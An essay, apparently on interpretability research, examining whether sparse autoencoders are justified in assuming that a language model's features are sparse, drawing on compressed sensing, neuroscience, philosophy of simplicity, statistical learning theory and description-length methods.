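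Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement can do much better, even if the storage and reading directions differ. With too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interfere noticeably. This creates so many interfering pairs that at least 2K features must interfere with some single feature. At least K of them push its reading the same way, so an input that activates those K makes the reading wrong. The number of dimensions must therefore be at least proportional to (K²/ln K) ln(M/K).

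A version of this lower bound covers features that are either present or absent, which the network only has to detect with a threshold. In that version, adding a constant and applying an increasing activation function such as ReLU does not help. The table applies the formulas to a million features, ignoring all constants.

| Active at once | Dimensions enough for L1 recovery | Dimensions needed for linear reading | Dimensions enough for linear reading |
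|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 190 | 1,100 | 4,000 |
| 38 | 390 | 4,000 | 19,900 |
| 50 | 500 | 6,300 | 34,500 |

By these estimates, linear reading is possible in 4,096 dimensions with 17 active features, but not with many more than 38. The earlier example with 50 active features, which seemed to fit easily, no longer does. The constants also matter a good deal. Garg and colleagues' proof of how many dimensions are enough uses randomly chosen directions. If we restore its constants and allow errors of up to one half, it guarantees linear reading in 4,096 dimensions with only four active features.

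This strengthens the capacity argument in one respect. If a network must read a million features linearly, they have to be far sparser than the classical estimate suggests. But the lower bound is for the worst case, in which any K features may occur together and the network must always read all of them correctly. Shi and colleagues point out that average accuracy can behave differently. For example, the nonlinear decoder for two features in one number fails whenever both are present but does well on average when both are rare. A network trained to predict text can tolerate rare failures, particularly on combinations of features that hardly ever occur.

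A network also may not need to read every feature separately. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer makes only as many linear readings as it has neurons. A layer with 16,000 neurons cannot give a separate neuron to each of a million features. Perhaps different layers read different features, or each neuron responds to a useful combination of features. In either case, the requirement behind the table is too strict, and the network could have more features active than the table allows.

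### The analogy with brains

Sparse coding was a theory of vision before anyone applied it to language models. Olshausen and Field (1996) trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs, each from a few active elements. The elements it learned were small, oriented and edge-like, and they resembled the patterns that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex, even though the model had received no information about the cortex. According to Bal, an SAE is the same mathematical object trained on a language model's activations.

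The usual explanation for such a code in the brain is efficiency. Neurons use energy when they fire, so a code with few active neurons uses less energy. If each natural image comes from a few causes, such as an edge here and a curve there, a sparse code may also separate those causes and make them easier for later stages to use. The argument by analogy is that a language model also learns to represent natural data with limited resources, so it might learn a similar code.

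The energy argument does not carry over to artificial neural networks. An ordinary network does the same multiplications whether or not an activation is zero, and the usual training loss for a language model does not penalize activity. That leaves the suggestion that sparse codes are useful for representing natural data.

Neuroscientists disagree about that too. In *Questioning the Role of Sparse Coding in the Brain*, Spanne and Jörntell (2015) argued that the experimental support for sparse coding is weaker than many of their colleagues assume, and that sparse codes have drawbacks, especially for generalisation. If each stimulus activates only a few neurons, two similar stimuli may share hardly any of them, and what the brain learns about one may not transfer to the other. The animal-drawing network, by contrast, can generalise to drawing a unicorn because its fifty variables are dense and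 combine freely.

Even if the visual cortex does use a sparse code, the comparison with a language model is indirect. Olshausen and Field's sparse elements correspond to neurons, which researchers can record. Under the superposition hypothesis, a language model's neurons are not the sparse elements, because each one responds to many features. In an SAE, the activation vector corresponds to the photograph and the latents to the cortical neurons. To use the analogy, we would therefore have to show that activation vectors, like natural images, are built from a few causes at a time. That returns us to the argument from the data, with its doubtful inference from the world to the network.

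### What follows if features outnumber dimensions

The arguments from data and from brains make sparsity a plausible guess, based on experience with similar cases. The strength of the argument from data depends on how closely the network's variables follow the structure of the world, and that of the argument from brains on how closely the network's training resembles whatever shaped the cortex. Neither justifies much confidence in any particular probability.

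The capacity argument can give a firmer reason to expect sparse features, but only a conditional one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes this argument. It starts from the expectation that features are accessible from the activation vector, notes that compressed sensing makes this possible when few features are active and the dictionary is well-behaved, and includes sparsity in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis. This shows that sparse features could be recovered, but a separate argument is needed to show that dense ones could not.

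The spark condition gives a reason to expect sparse features if the features can take any strength and occur in any combination. It limits K, the number of features active at once, to half the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 2,048 of a million features (0.2%) can be active, no matter how powerful the decoder is.

Features that are either present or absent could escape this limit only if the network had infinite precision. Shi and colleagues give a general bound on how many states a layer can distinguish. An activation vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, enough to specify any set of up to about 7,800 features out of a million, which is again below 1%. If more features could be active in any combination, some combinations would have to share an activation vector.

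Both calculations assume that the features can vary freely, and the conclusion is false without this assumption. For example, a vector with two entries could have three features: the first entry, the second entry and their sum. The vector is an exact weighted sum of three directions, with these features as the strengths, and each feature can be read linearly. There are more features than dimensions, yet all three are usually active. A network could have many dense features like these, each determined by the others.

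The argument therefore depends on three conditions. If a network has many more features than dimensions, the features can occur in nearly any combination, and something can read them all out, then only a small fraction can be active at once. This is a good argument for anyone who accepts all three. The animal-drawing network doesn't meet the first, because it has fifty variables and perhaps thousands of dimensions.

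The limit of 2,048 active features is also loose. It is compatible with an average of 30 or of 1,500, so a researcher who sets K to 32 is assuming far more sparsity than the conditional supports.

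## Can a preference for simplicity be justified without assuming that the truth is simple?

The arguments from data, capacity and brains are meant to show that a network's features are probably sparse, but each depends on assumptions about the network that may be false. A researcher could instead argue that we should prefer simple answers whether or not the truth is simple. Philosophers and statisticians have developed several arguments of this kind, mostly about scientific theories and predictive models. Some of them are good arguments for their original purpose, but finding the parts of a network is a different purpose.

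### Evidence of truth, background knowledge or strategy

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, the traditional reason for preferring simpler theories was that nature is simple. Newton asserted this, and Einstein inferred it from the past success of simple theories in physics. But that success may only show that physicists have so far worked on the problems with simple solutions.

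The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that we have to accept the link between simplicity and truth as a fundamental a priori principle. He thinks it obvious that the criteria scientists use to judge theories, which include simplicity, reliably lead them to the more probable ones. He also thinks that neither experience nor any more basic principle can establish the link. If he is right, we have some reason to expect simple answers before examining any network. But his argument starts from an intuition, so it gives people who don't share that intuition no reason to accept his conclusion.

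Bayesian statisticians can express a view like Swinburne's by giving simpler theories a higher prior probability, which Harold Jeffreys called the simplicity postulate. The rules of probability do not justify this advantage and are sometimes inconsistent with it. Karl Popper pointed out that a special case can never be more probable than the general claim it falls under. For example, if at most 30 features are active on any token, then at most 300 are, so the first claim cannot be more probable than the second, even if it seems simpler. Defenders of the postulate reply that it applies only to claims that exclude each other, such as "at most 30" and "between 31 and 300". That avoids the contradiction, but we would still need a reason to favour the smaller number.

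Elliott Sober argues that many appeals to simplicity are really appeals to background knowledge. Some biologists reject explanations based on group selection, in which a trait spreads because it benefits the group, as less parsimonious than explanations based on individual selection. In Sober's view, their preference rests on a belief that the conditions for group selection are rare. If that belief is wrong, parsimony is no further reason to prefer individual selection. John Norton makes a similar claim about scientific inference in general.

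On this account, calling sparsity a simple assumption gives no further reason to prefer sparse codes. The preference is only as reasonable as the background knowledge behind it, which here consists of the arguments about rare concepts and limited capacity.

Another option is to defend the preference as a strategy. Oliver Schulte gives the example of a search for a particle that may not exist. If we deny that it exists until someone detects it, we change our minds at most once. If we instead assume that it exists until 10,000 attempts to detect it have failed, we may change our minds twice, because the next attempt could succeed. The first policy is more efficient, and we can know this without knowing whether the particle exists.

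Schulte's argument requires detections to be conclusive, but an active latent isn't conclusive evidence that a network has the corresponding feature. An SAE trained on data with no sparse structure would also have active latents. Statistical learning theory provides a strategic argument that works better with noisy evidence.

### Why small classes give better guarantees

Statistical learning theory studies when a method that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. In two papers, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has used this theory to defend a preference for simplicity. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) sets out what he calls the core argument, which concerns problems with two possible labels, such as deciding whether a text is in French.

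A hypothesis is a rule that gives every text a label. Its training error is the fraction of the m training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The theory assumes that training and new examples all come independently from the same unknown distribution.

Suppose we choose one hypothesis before seeing any data. By the law of large numbers, its training error will probably be close to its true error. With 10,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the two differ by no more than 0.014.

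This reasoning fails if we choose the hypothesis with the lowest training error after looking at the data, because that hypothesis may fit the data only by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets every flip right, but that person is no better than the others at predicting the next flip. To trust a hypothesis chosen this way, we need training error to be close to true error for every hypothesis we could have chosen, all at once. This property is called uniform convergence.

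For a finite class H containing |H| hypotheses, we can calculate how close the errors will be. Hoeffding's inequality states that for any one hypothesis, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). The probability that at least one hypothesis has such a gap is therefore at most |H| times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure we are willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

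ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.02 for a class of 2¹⁰ hypotheses and about 0.19 for a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The larger class would need about 656,000 examples to reach the same ε as the smaller one.

Uniform convergence also tells us how good our choice is compared with the alternatives. Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest true error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

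true error of ĥ ≤ training error of ĥ + ε ≤ training error of h* + ε ≤ true error of h* + 2ε

The middle step holds because no hypothesis in the class has a lower training error than ĥ. In the smaller class, ĥ is therefore within about 0.05 of the best hypothesis. In the larger class, we can guarantee only that it is within about 0.37, which is too loose to be very useful.

Many classes are infinite, so instead of counting hypotheses, learning theorists measure a class's capacity, which is how flexibly it can fit data. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a hypothesis for every way of labelling them. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points arranged in a triangle, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is three. The field's central theorem is that a class has uniform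 convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The error term is then proportional to √((VC dimension − ln δ)/m).

Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants these guarantees should keep the class of hypotheses simple, meaning low in capacity. The argument doesn't assume that the true rule is simple, because the guarantees hold for every distribution the examples might come from, including ones in which the correct label depends on the text in a very complicated way.

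But this kind of simplicity is a property of the class, not of the individual hypotheses in it. A class of 1,024 long, convoluted rules has the same bound as a class of 1,024 short ones, provided we choose the class before seeing the data. Sterkenburg notes that Judea Pearl made this point in 1978. Short rules do tend to form small classes, because any one language has few short descriptions, but the guarantee comes from the small number of rules.

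### Trading fit for simplicity

A low-capacity class can still contain only bad hypotheses. If a class has a single hypothesis, for example, its training error is an excellent guide to its true error, but both might be very high. A smaller class makes it easier to find the best hypothesis in the class, but that hypothesis is usually worse than the best one in a larger class. The core argument covers only the first effect, and we need knowledge of the problem to judge the second.

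In the 2026 sequel to *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg defends structural risk minimisation, which manages part of this trade-off automatically. The method divides a large class of hypotheses into a sequence of subclasses, each with its own error term. It then chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and its subclass's error term. This is a form of regularisation, which means penalising complexity during training.

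Suppose the smaller of the two finite classes above is contained in the larger, and we give each class half of the 5% risk of failure. The error terms become 0.0238 for the small class and 0.1868 for the large one. A hypothesis outside the small class is therefore chosen only if its training error is more than 0.163 below the best in the small class. If the best training errors are 0.10 in the small class and 0.02 in the large one, the bounds on true error are about 0.12 and 0.21, and the method chooses from the small class. If the best training error in the small class is instead 0.30, its bound is about 0.32, and the method chooses from the large class.

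Sterkenburg calls the case for this method luckiness reasoning, after an idea of the statistician Peter Grünwald. We are lucky if the small class contains a hypothesis as good as any in the large one. We can then guarantee that our choice is within 0.05 of the best, whereas searching the large class without a penalty would guarantee only that it is within 0.37. If we are unlucky, the guarantee weakens only slightly, from 0.3733 to 0.3735.

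Finer divisions also give a large advantage. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and finds that the 25th has about half the error term it would have without the division. By the same formula, with natural logarithms, 95 of the 100 classes get a tighter bound, and the bound for the last class is about 2% looser.

This does little to help someone who is unlucky, since the bound for the large class was too weak to begin with. Sterkenburg answers that we will probably find out if we are unlucky. If the method chooses a hypothesis from an early class and its training error is high, the tight bound implies that its true error is probably high too. If it chooses from a late class despite the penalty, our ordering of the classes was probably a poor match for the problem. In both cases we have reason to start again with different classes.

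Sterkenburg does not fully prove one premise of the argument. He shows that minimising training error alone cannot give a guarantee of the required kind when the whole class has infinite VC dimension. He has not proved that every other method without a trade-off also fails, though he finds it hard to imagine one that would succeed. He also leaves open how the argument applies to modern deep learning, where very flexible models often predict well without explicit regularisation.

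### The guarantee depends on the class

The bound guarantees only that our choice will be nearly as good as the best hypothesis in the class we started with. If every hypothesis in that class is bad, our choice will be bad too. The "no free lunch" theorems show that this limitation is unavoidable. For any class simple enough to have the guarantee, there are distributions on which it does badly and another class does well.

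Structural risk minimisation also depends on the ordering of the subclasses. We usually put straight lines before quadratic curves, but the theory gives no reason to do so. We could choose a small set of elaborate curves in advance, put it first, and get an equally valid guarantee.

On Norton's view of inference, the argument appears circular, since the ordering helps only if it matches the facts. Sterkenburg accepts that a better match gives a stronger guarantee, but replies that a strategy can be sensible without being a claim about the world. Dividing a class and penalising the later parts does little harm even when the ordering is wrong, so it makes sense for someone who has no idea whether the ordering is right.

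I think this reply justifies regularisation in general, but it doesn't support any particular ordering. A researcher defending sparsity needs that support, because sparsity is one preference among many. The reply gives no more reason to put sparse codes first than, say, codes with independent latents.

### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

Sterkenburg limits his conclusion to predictive accuracy. To apply the argument to SAEs, we can treat each setting of an SAE's weights as a hypothesis and its average reconstruction error as its true error. If reconstruction errors stay within fixed limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives similar bounds. An SAE that reconstructs its training data well will then probably also reconstruct new activation vectors from the same distribution well.

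But researchers train SAEs to find out which features a network has, and a dictionary can generalise perfectly while getting the features wrong. The axis and diagonal dictionaries from the earlier example never make errors on new data, but if the network's features lie along the axes, the diagonal dictionary gets both features wrong.

The same thing can happen when the code is sparse. If all requests for the same animal produce nearly the same fifty numbers in the animal-drawing network, an SAE with one latent per animal will reconstruct new requests very well, even though its latents are not the network's variables. The SAE would fail on a unicorn, but the guarantee covers only requests from the same distribution as the training data.

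The penalty in learning theory also serves a different purpose from the one in an SAE. The error term shrinks as the number of examples, m, grows, so the reason to prefer a small class weakens. With a million examples instead of 10,000, the term for the class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses falls from 0.19 to 0.019. The same is true of the penalty in the Akaike information criterion, which Malcolm Forster and Sober use in their defence of simplicity. The criterion estimates a model's predictive accuracy as (log-likelihood − k)/N, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and N the number of data points, so the penalty k/N becomes negligible in large samples.

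More activation vectors would not reduce an SAE's need for a sparsity penalty, because they would not settle the choice between the axes and the diagonals. Sparsity also does not reduce the number of weights that training adjusts. An SAE with 4,096 latents and 768 dimensions has about 3.1 million numbers in its dictionary whether 4 or 400 latents are active at a time. Learning theory's reasons for simplicity concern the danger of fitting noise, whereas the penalty's main purpose is to choose between dictionaries that fit equally well.

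Sterkenburg's argument is attractive because its guarantees hold for every distribution, so it needs no assumption about the truth. For the goal of finding features, we could similarly argue that anyone who wants a unique dictionary has to assume something, such as sparsity. But this argument does need an assumption about the truth, because the uniqueness theorems for sparse codes apply only if the data really are sparse.

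Sterkenburg's point about finding out that we were unlucky applies in part to SAEs. If an SAE with 40 active latents leaves a large reconstruction error, either the sparsity limit was too strict or training went badly, and a researcher can respond to that. A small error is much less informative, because a wrong dictionary can also produce a small error.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two uses of Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not posit more things than necessary. An "agnostic" razor drops something from a theory because the evidence gives no reason to include it, while an "atheistic" razor denies that the thing exists. When an SAE sets a latent to zero, this supports at most the agnostic conclusion that the reconstruction did not need the latent enough to justify the penalty. The feature may still be weakly present, and the network may still use it.

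### The bet on sparsity

Statisticians have a more direct argument for sparse methods, which Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman called the "bet on sparsity" in 2001. As Tibshirani later stated it, L1 methods assume that the truth is sparse in some basis. If it is, they can estimate the parameters efficiently, but if it is dense, no method can recover the underlying model without a large amount of data for each parameter. A researcher should therefore use a sparse method, because it does well when the truth is sparse and no worse than other methods when it is dense.

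In a comment on *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis*, Gelman compares the bet on sparsity to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because we gain everything if he exists and lose little if he doesn't. Both arguments leave out some possibilities, a flaw for which Pascal's wager is notorious.

A method can predict well without recovering the true model. Ridge regression can predict well when many variables each have a small effect. A commenter on Gelman's blog who had tried L1 and squared penalties on several text problems reported that the squared penalty often predicted held-out data better.

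A dense truth may have some other structure, such as independent factors, that a different method could exploit. A researcher who bets on sparsity would then miss the answer that the other method would have found. The bet assumes that no method works in dense problems, which is most plausible when features outnumber dimensions. In that case, if too many features are active, an activation vector has more than one possible code even when the dictionary is known, and more text adds no information about that vector. The bet is therefore better for a researcher who already has reason to expect superposition.

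Gelman's main objection comes from social science, where he thinks no effect is exactly zero. He argues that if the truth is a continuous mixture of effects, there is no short list of true causes, so failing to find one is no loss. He expects other fields to be different. A chemist can look for the key compounds in a substance, and an image-analysis program can search for cars in a street.

A commenter on Gelman's blog objected that every useful model is sparse in a sense, since it leaves out countless variables and so treats their effects as zero. The commenter added that many small effects are close enough to zero to ignore. Gelman replied that a sparse model could approximate a few large effects and many tiny ones well, but that the effects in his problems come in every size, so any cut-off would be arbitrary.

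Interpretability researchers can't simply adopt Gelman's attitude to dense problems, because they want to know what the parts are. They should expect to find distinct parts if a network is more like a chemical mixture, which has a definite set of components, but not if it is more like a society, where many factors have some influence. If features vary continuously in how much they influence the network's behaviour, a list of the forty active ones depends on the cutoff the researcher chose.

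Gelman still uses sparse models, even where he thinks reality is dense, because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and less sensitive to the details of the prior. He doesn't consider resistance to overfitting a special advantage of sparsity, since other kinds of strong penalty also prevent overfitting. He therefore accepts the claim about the reader and part of the claim about method, but rejects the claim about the world for his own problems.

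Even when betting on simplicity is reasonable, the bet gives no reason to believe what the method returns. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, and only one of them is treatable. If the treatment is harmless, a doctor should prescribe it without waiting to find out which disease the patient has. This is the right decision even if the treatable disease is unlikely, and prescribing the treatment doesn't change the probability that the patient has that disease.

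A sparse method gives a sparse answer whether the truth is sparse or dense. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a network's features are sparse, and trains an SAE that would have produced a low L0 in either case. The low L0 leaves the probability at 30%. Suppose the latents are also easy to interpret, and that the chance of this was 90% if the features are sparse and 60% if they are dense. The probability then rises to 39%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a larger increase would require a result that is much less likely if the features are dense than if they are sparse. The reasons for betting on sparsity concern what we stand to gain, so they can't supply this evidence.

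The comparison with a harmless treatment also doesn't hold if people act on the answer. A researcher who uses latents to get ideas for further experiments loses some time if the bet fails. If a company relied on the same latents to conclude that a model had no representation of some dangerous property, a failed bet could do much more harm, which the original argument doesn't account for.

### Putting a prior on sparsity itself

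A researcher who doesn't want to assume sparsity can estimate the degree of sparsity from the data. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017) did this in *Economic Predictions with Big Data* for six well-known economic datasets. Each involved predicting an outcome, such as economic growth or stock returns, from many possible predictors.

They used a spike and slab prior. Each predictor's coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − q, and otherwise comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so q is the expected share of predictors that matter. Before seeing the data, they treated every value of q as equally likely.

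They also estimate the variance of the Gaussian from the data. A small variance shrinks all the nonzero coefficients, which prevents overfitting without removing any predictors. They point out that if the model could prevent overfitting only by removing predictors, its results would be sparse almost by construction.

The results concentrated on very low values of q in only one of the six datasets, the one on the decline in crime across US states. In the other five, the data supported including more than a handful of predictors. These data were also much less informative about which predictors to include than about how many. A sparse method that reports a single short list hides this uncertainty, and the researchers call the result an "illusion of sparsity". Their model predicted new data better than sparse models did in all six cases.

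Giannone and colleagues tested whether the method could detect sparsity using artificial data with 100 predictors and 200 observations, in which 5, 10 or all 100 of the predictors mattered. The estimates of q were mostly close to the truth when the predictors explained a quarter or a half of the variation in the outcome, but they tended towards zero when the predictors explained only 5%, which made the problem look sparser than it was. The researchers also tried the lasso, a standard regression method with an L1 penalty. It greatly overestimated sparsity when all 100 predictors mattered, because the penalty set many of the small coefficients to zero.

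The lasso result is direct evidence that an L1 method can give a sparse answer when the truth is dense. That result is for regression with known predictors. An SAE also has to learn its dictionary, and the extra freedom probably makes the problem worse. Giannone and colleagues note that whether a model is sparse depends on the variables used to describe it, and that one can always construct variables afterwards that make it sparse. They therefore ask only about sparsity in the original predictors, which economists chose in advance. An SAE has no predictors chosen in advance, and SAE training selects directions partly because they make the codes sparse.

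In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2021) disputed the economic conclusion. They found that the estimated pattern of sparsity was sensitive to the prior on the coefficients, and suggested that sparsity might not be an illusion.

Suppose, for example, that 5 of 100 coefficients equal 1, the other 95 equal 0.05, and a model uses a single Gaussian for the coefficients it treats as nonzero. If the model includes only the five large ones, it leaves out 95 real effects. If it includes all 100, the best-fitting Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.23, which makes a coefficient of 1 extremely improbable. A prior with heavier tails could include all 100 without making the large ones so improbable. The estimate of q therefore depends on what we assume about the sizes of the nonzero coefficients.

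Giannone and colleagues had acknowledged that their method might do badly if the Gaussian was a poor approximation. They tried a version with two Gaussians, one wide and one narrow, and reported similar results. Their weaker claim, that some reasonable priors do not lead to sparse conclusions on these data, holds even if the criticism is right. It shows that the data alone did not establish sparsity, though not that the truth is dense.

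Anyone who tried to estimate how many features are active in a network, instead of fixing K in advance, would face the same difficulty. They would have to assume something about how strong features are when present, because otherwise they could not tell a weak feature from an absent one. Estimating sparsity is still better than assuming it, because the estimate can turn out to be dense.

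## Which kind of simplicity should a method prefer?

Structural risk minimisation works with any ordering of hypotheses, so the researcher has to supply one. Likewise, researchers cannot use the rule "prefer the simpler explanation" to choose between two dictionaries until they specify how to measure simplicity, and the common measures often rank dictionaries differently.

### Entities, bits and programs

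*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which interpretability researchers needed a rule for choosing between explanations. Two teams studied the same algorithmic task and explained what appeared to be the same model. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradicted each other.

To help settle such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science. These are properties that, in their view, make an explanation more likely to be true. Simplicity is one of them, and they distinguish three ways to measure it:

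- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is its description length in bits, given some background theory.
- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

An SAE's L0 is a measure of parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that counting entities treats a complex entity the same as a trivial one.

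Conciseness and Kolmogorov complexity can also differ. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions contains about 12.6 million numbers, or about 100 million bits at 8 bits each. But if a researcher filled the dictionary using a pseudo-random number generator, a program of a few lines could reproduce it. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice researchers choose between counting entities and counting bits.

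Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace the characters and still predict the same winter. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis has no parts we could swap this way. Formally, an explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity.

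By this standard, they find SAE explanations too easy to adjust. Some latents improve the reconstruction but have little effect on the network's output, so they act as free parameters. Researchers also enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents without a clear reason. The criticism is fair, but the standard's formal definition includes a complexity term, so applying it still requires choosing a measure of complexity.

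### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing SAEs by description length. They imagine sending a network's activation vectors to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each vector. With enough vectors, the cost of the decoder becomes negligible and the codes account for nearly all the bits. If the dictionary has D latents and each nonzero value takes B bits, a code costs at most about

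L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because the sender has to say which latents are active as well as how strongly.

Suppose one SAE uses 32 active latents out of 16,384, another uses 26 out of 1,048,576, and both reconstruct the data equally well. At 8 bits per value, their codes cost

32 × (14 + 8) = 704 bits

26 × (20 + 8) = 728 bits

The second SAE's code is sparser but longer, so a researcher who minimises L0 would choose it, while one who minimises description length would choose the first.

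Ayonrinde and colleagues compared an existing GPT-2 SAE with two extremes. The SAE had 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active, and took 1,405 bits per token. At the dense extreme, sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly took 5,376 bits. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens took 13,993 bits.

The last figure is too high. A reader of the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* could not reproduce it, and the authors explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits for naming the latent by the 7 bits for its value. Their formula adds them, giving 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest code, but it has an advantage because it reconstructs only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the enormous dictionary that the sparse extreme would need.

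They also tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, by training SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values but the same error on test images. They then rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits and calculated each latent's entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to send its value with the best possible code. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents contained small fragments of digits. Wide dictionaries with few active latents contained nearly whole digits, much like the training images. The SAE with the shortest description fell between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

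Strokes are a sensible way to divide up handwriting, and L0 alone would have favoured the near-copies of whole digits. But these SAEs were trained on the images themselves, not on a network's activations. The experiment therefore shows that minimising description length can find good parts for pictures, but not that it finds the parts a network uses.

### Splitting, width and uniqueness

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept a split that introduces a new distinction, but not one that produces dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

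They analyse splitting with two features, A and B, that are each present or absent. An SAE can use one latent for each feature, or three latents that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The table applies their formulas to features that are each present on 10% of inputs.

| Both present on | Average L0, two latents | Average L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
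|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 favours splitting in both rows, while description length favours it only when the features usually occur together. Description length is an improvement on L0 if correlated features should have a latent for their combination. But a network might calculate A and B separately even though they usually appear together in text, and then the shorter description would not match the parts the network uses.

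The difference in bits also depends on how Ayonrinde and colleagues encode the latents. The two latents and the three latents contain the same information, since we can work out either set from the other. A code that described each set jointly would therefore need the same number of bits for both. The totals differ because the researchers encode each latent separately, so that people can understand each one without considering the others. They call this condition independent additivity.

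A slightly less restrictive code changes which dictionary is best. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" have an average L0 of 0.2 and take 0.938 bits to encode. An "animal" latent, followed by a "bird" latent that the sender transmits only when "animal" is active, has an average L0 of 0.3 but takes 0.922 bits. Minimising L0 never selects such a hierarchy, but minimising description length does if the code can make use of it.

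Description length also gives researchers a reason to stop enlarging the dictionary, but the best width depends on how much reconstruction error they tolerate. A commenter on the forum version asked whether one SAE could be better at a low bit count and another at a high one. The authors expected this to happen with a fixed number of bits per value, though they had not tested it rigorously.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add, citing an earlier work by Ayonrinde, that description length makes the explanation unique. This can't be true for all data, and the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are a counterexample. The axis dictionary and the diagonal dictionary both need six nonzero coefficients of the same sizes, so the two codes are equally long. Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but when two dictionaries nearly tie, small details of the code determine which one gives the shorter description.

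### Short in which language?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "Green" seems simpler than "grue", but someone who had learned "grue" and "bleen" first would find "green" more complicated, because it would mean "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise". How short a description is therefore depends on which words a language treats as basic.

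The axis and diagonal dictionaries have the same symmetry, since each direction in one is a combination of two directions in the other.

Even ordinary engineering choices between reasonable codes can reverse a ranking. If the two SAEs in the earlier example need 16 bits per value instead of 8, their codes are 960 and 936 bits long, so the sparser SAE now has the shorter code. But the formula uses unnecessary bits to record the order of the active latents. Without the order, the codes are about 842 and 848 bits long, and the less sparse SAE has the shorter code again.

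According to a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, changing the programming language changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the languages. This constant hardly matters when comparing very long descriptions. But the translator may be thousands of bits long, so the theorem can't settle which of two descriptions is simpler when they differ by only 24 bits.

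Researchers can agree on a code before they train anything, which prevents them from choosing one that favours their own dictionary and lets others repeat the comparison. When one description is thousands of bits shorter than another, most sensible codes will probably give the same ranking. Agreement still doesn't show that the code fits the network. For that, the things that have short descriptions in the code would have to be basic to the network's computation, which is an empirical claim.

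### Looking for simple parts in the weights

Another approach is to look for simplicity in the network's weights, which determine what it computes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It divides the full list of a network's weights into components of the same size and trains them to have three properties:

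- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible to produce its output on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves few layers, and its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

To encourage minimality, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k largest contributors, and trains them to reproduce the output without the others. Braun and colleagues justify all three properties with the principle that the shortest description is best.

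The first test of the method used Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, in which each feature has its own column of weights. The method found one component per column. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, but were about 7 to 11% too small. The second test used a network that had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function. More components mixed two functions when the neurons were spread over two layers.

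These experiments are a good test of the training procedure but a weaker test of the preference for simplicity. Braun and colleagues argued that the columns were the toy model's true mechanisms partly because they are faithful, minimal and simple. Finding the columns shows that the procedure can optimise these properties, but not that a network's mechanisms have them. The inputs were also sparse by design.

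*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the fixed k. The method divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. During training, it multiplies each piece by a random number between its g and 1, and the network's output has to stay the same. The network must therefore be able to do without any piece whose importance is zero on that input. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

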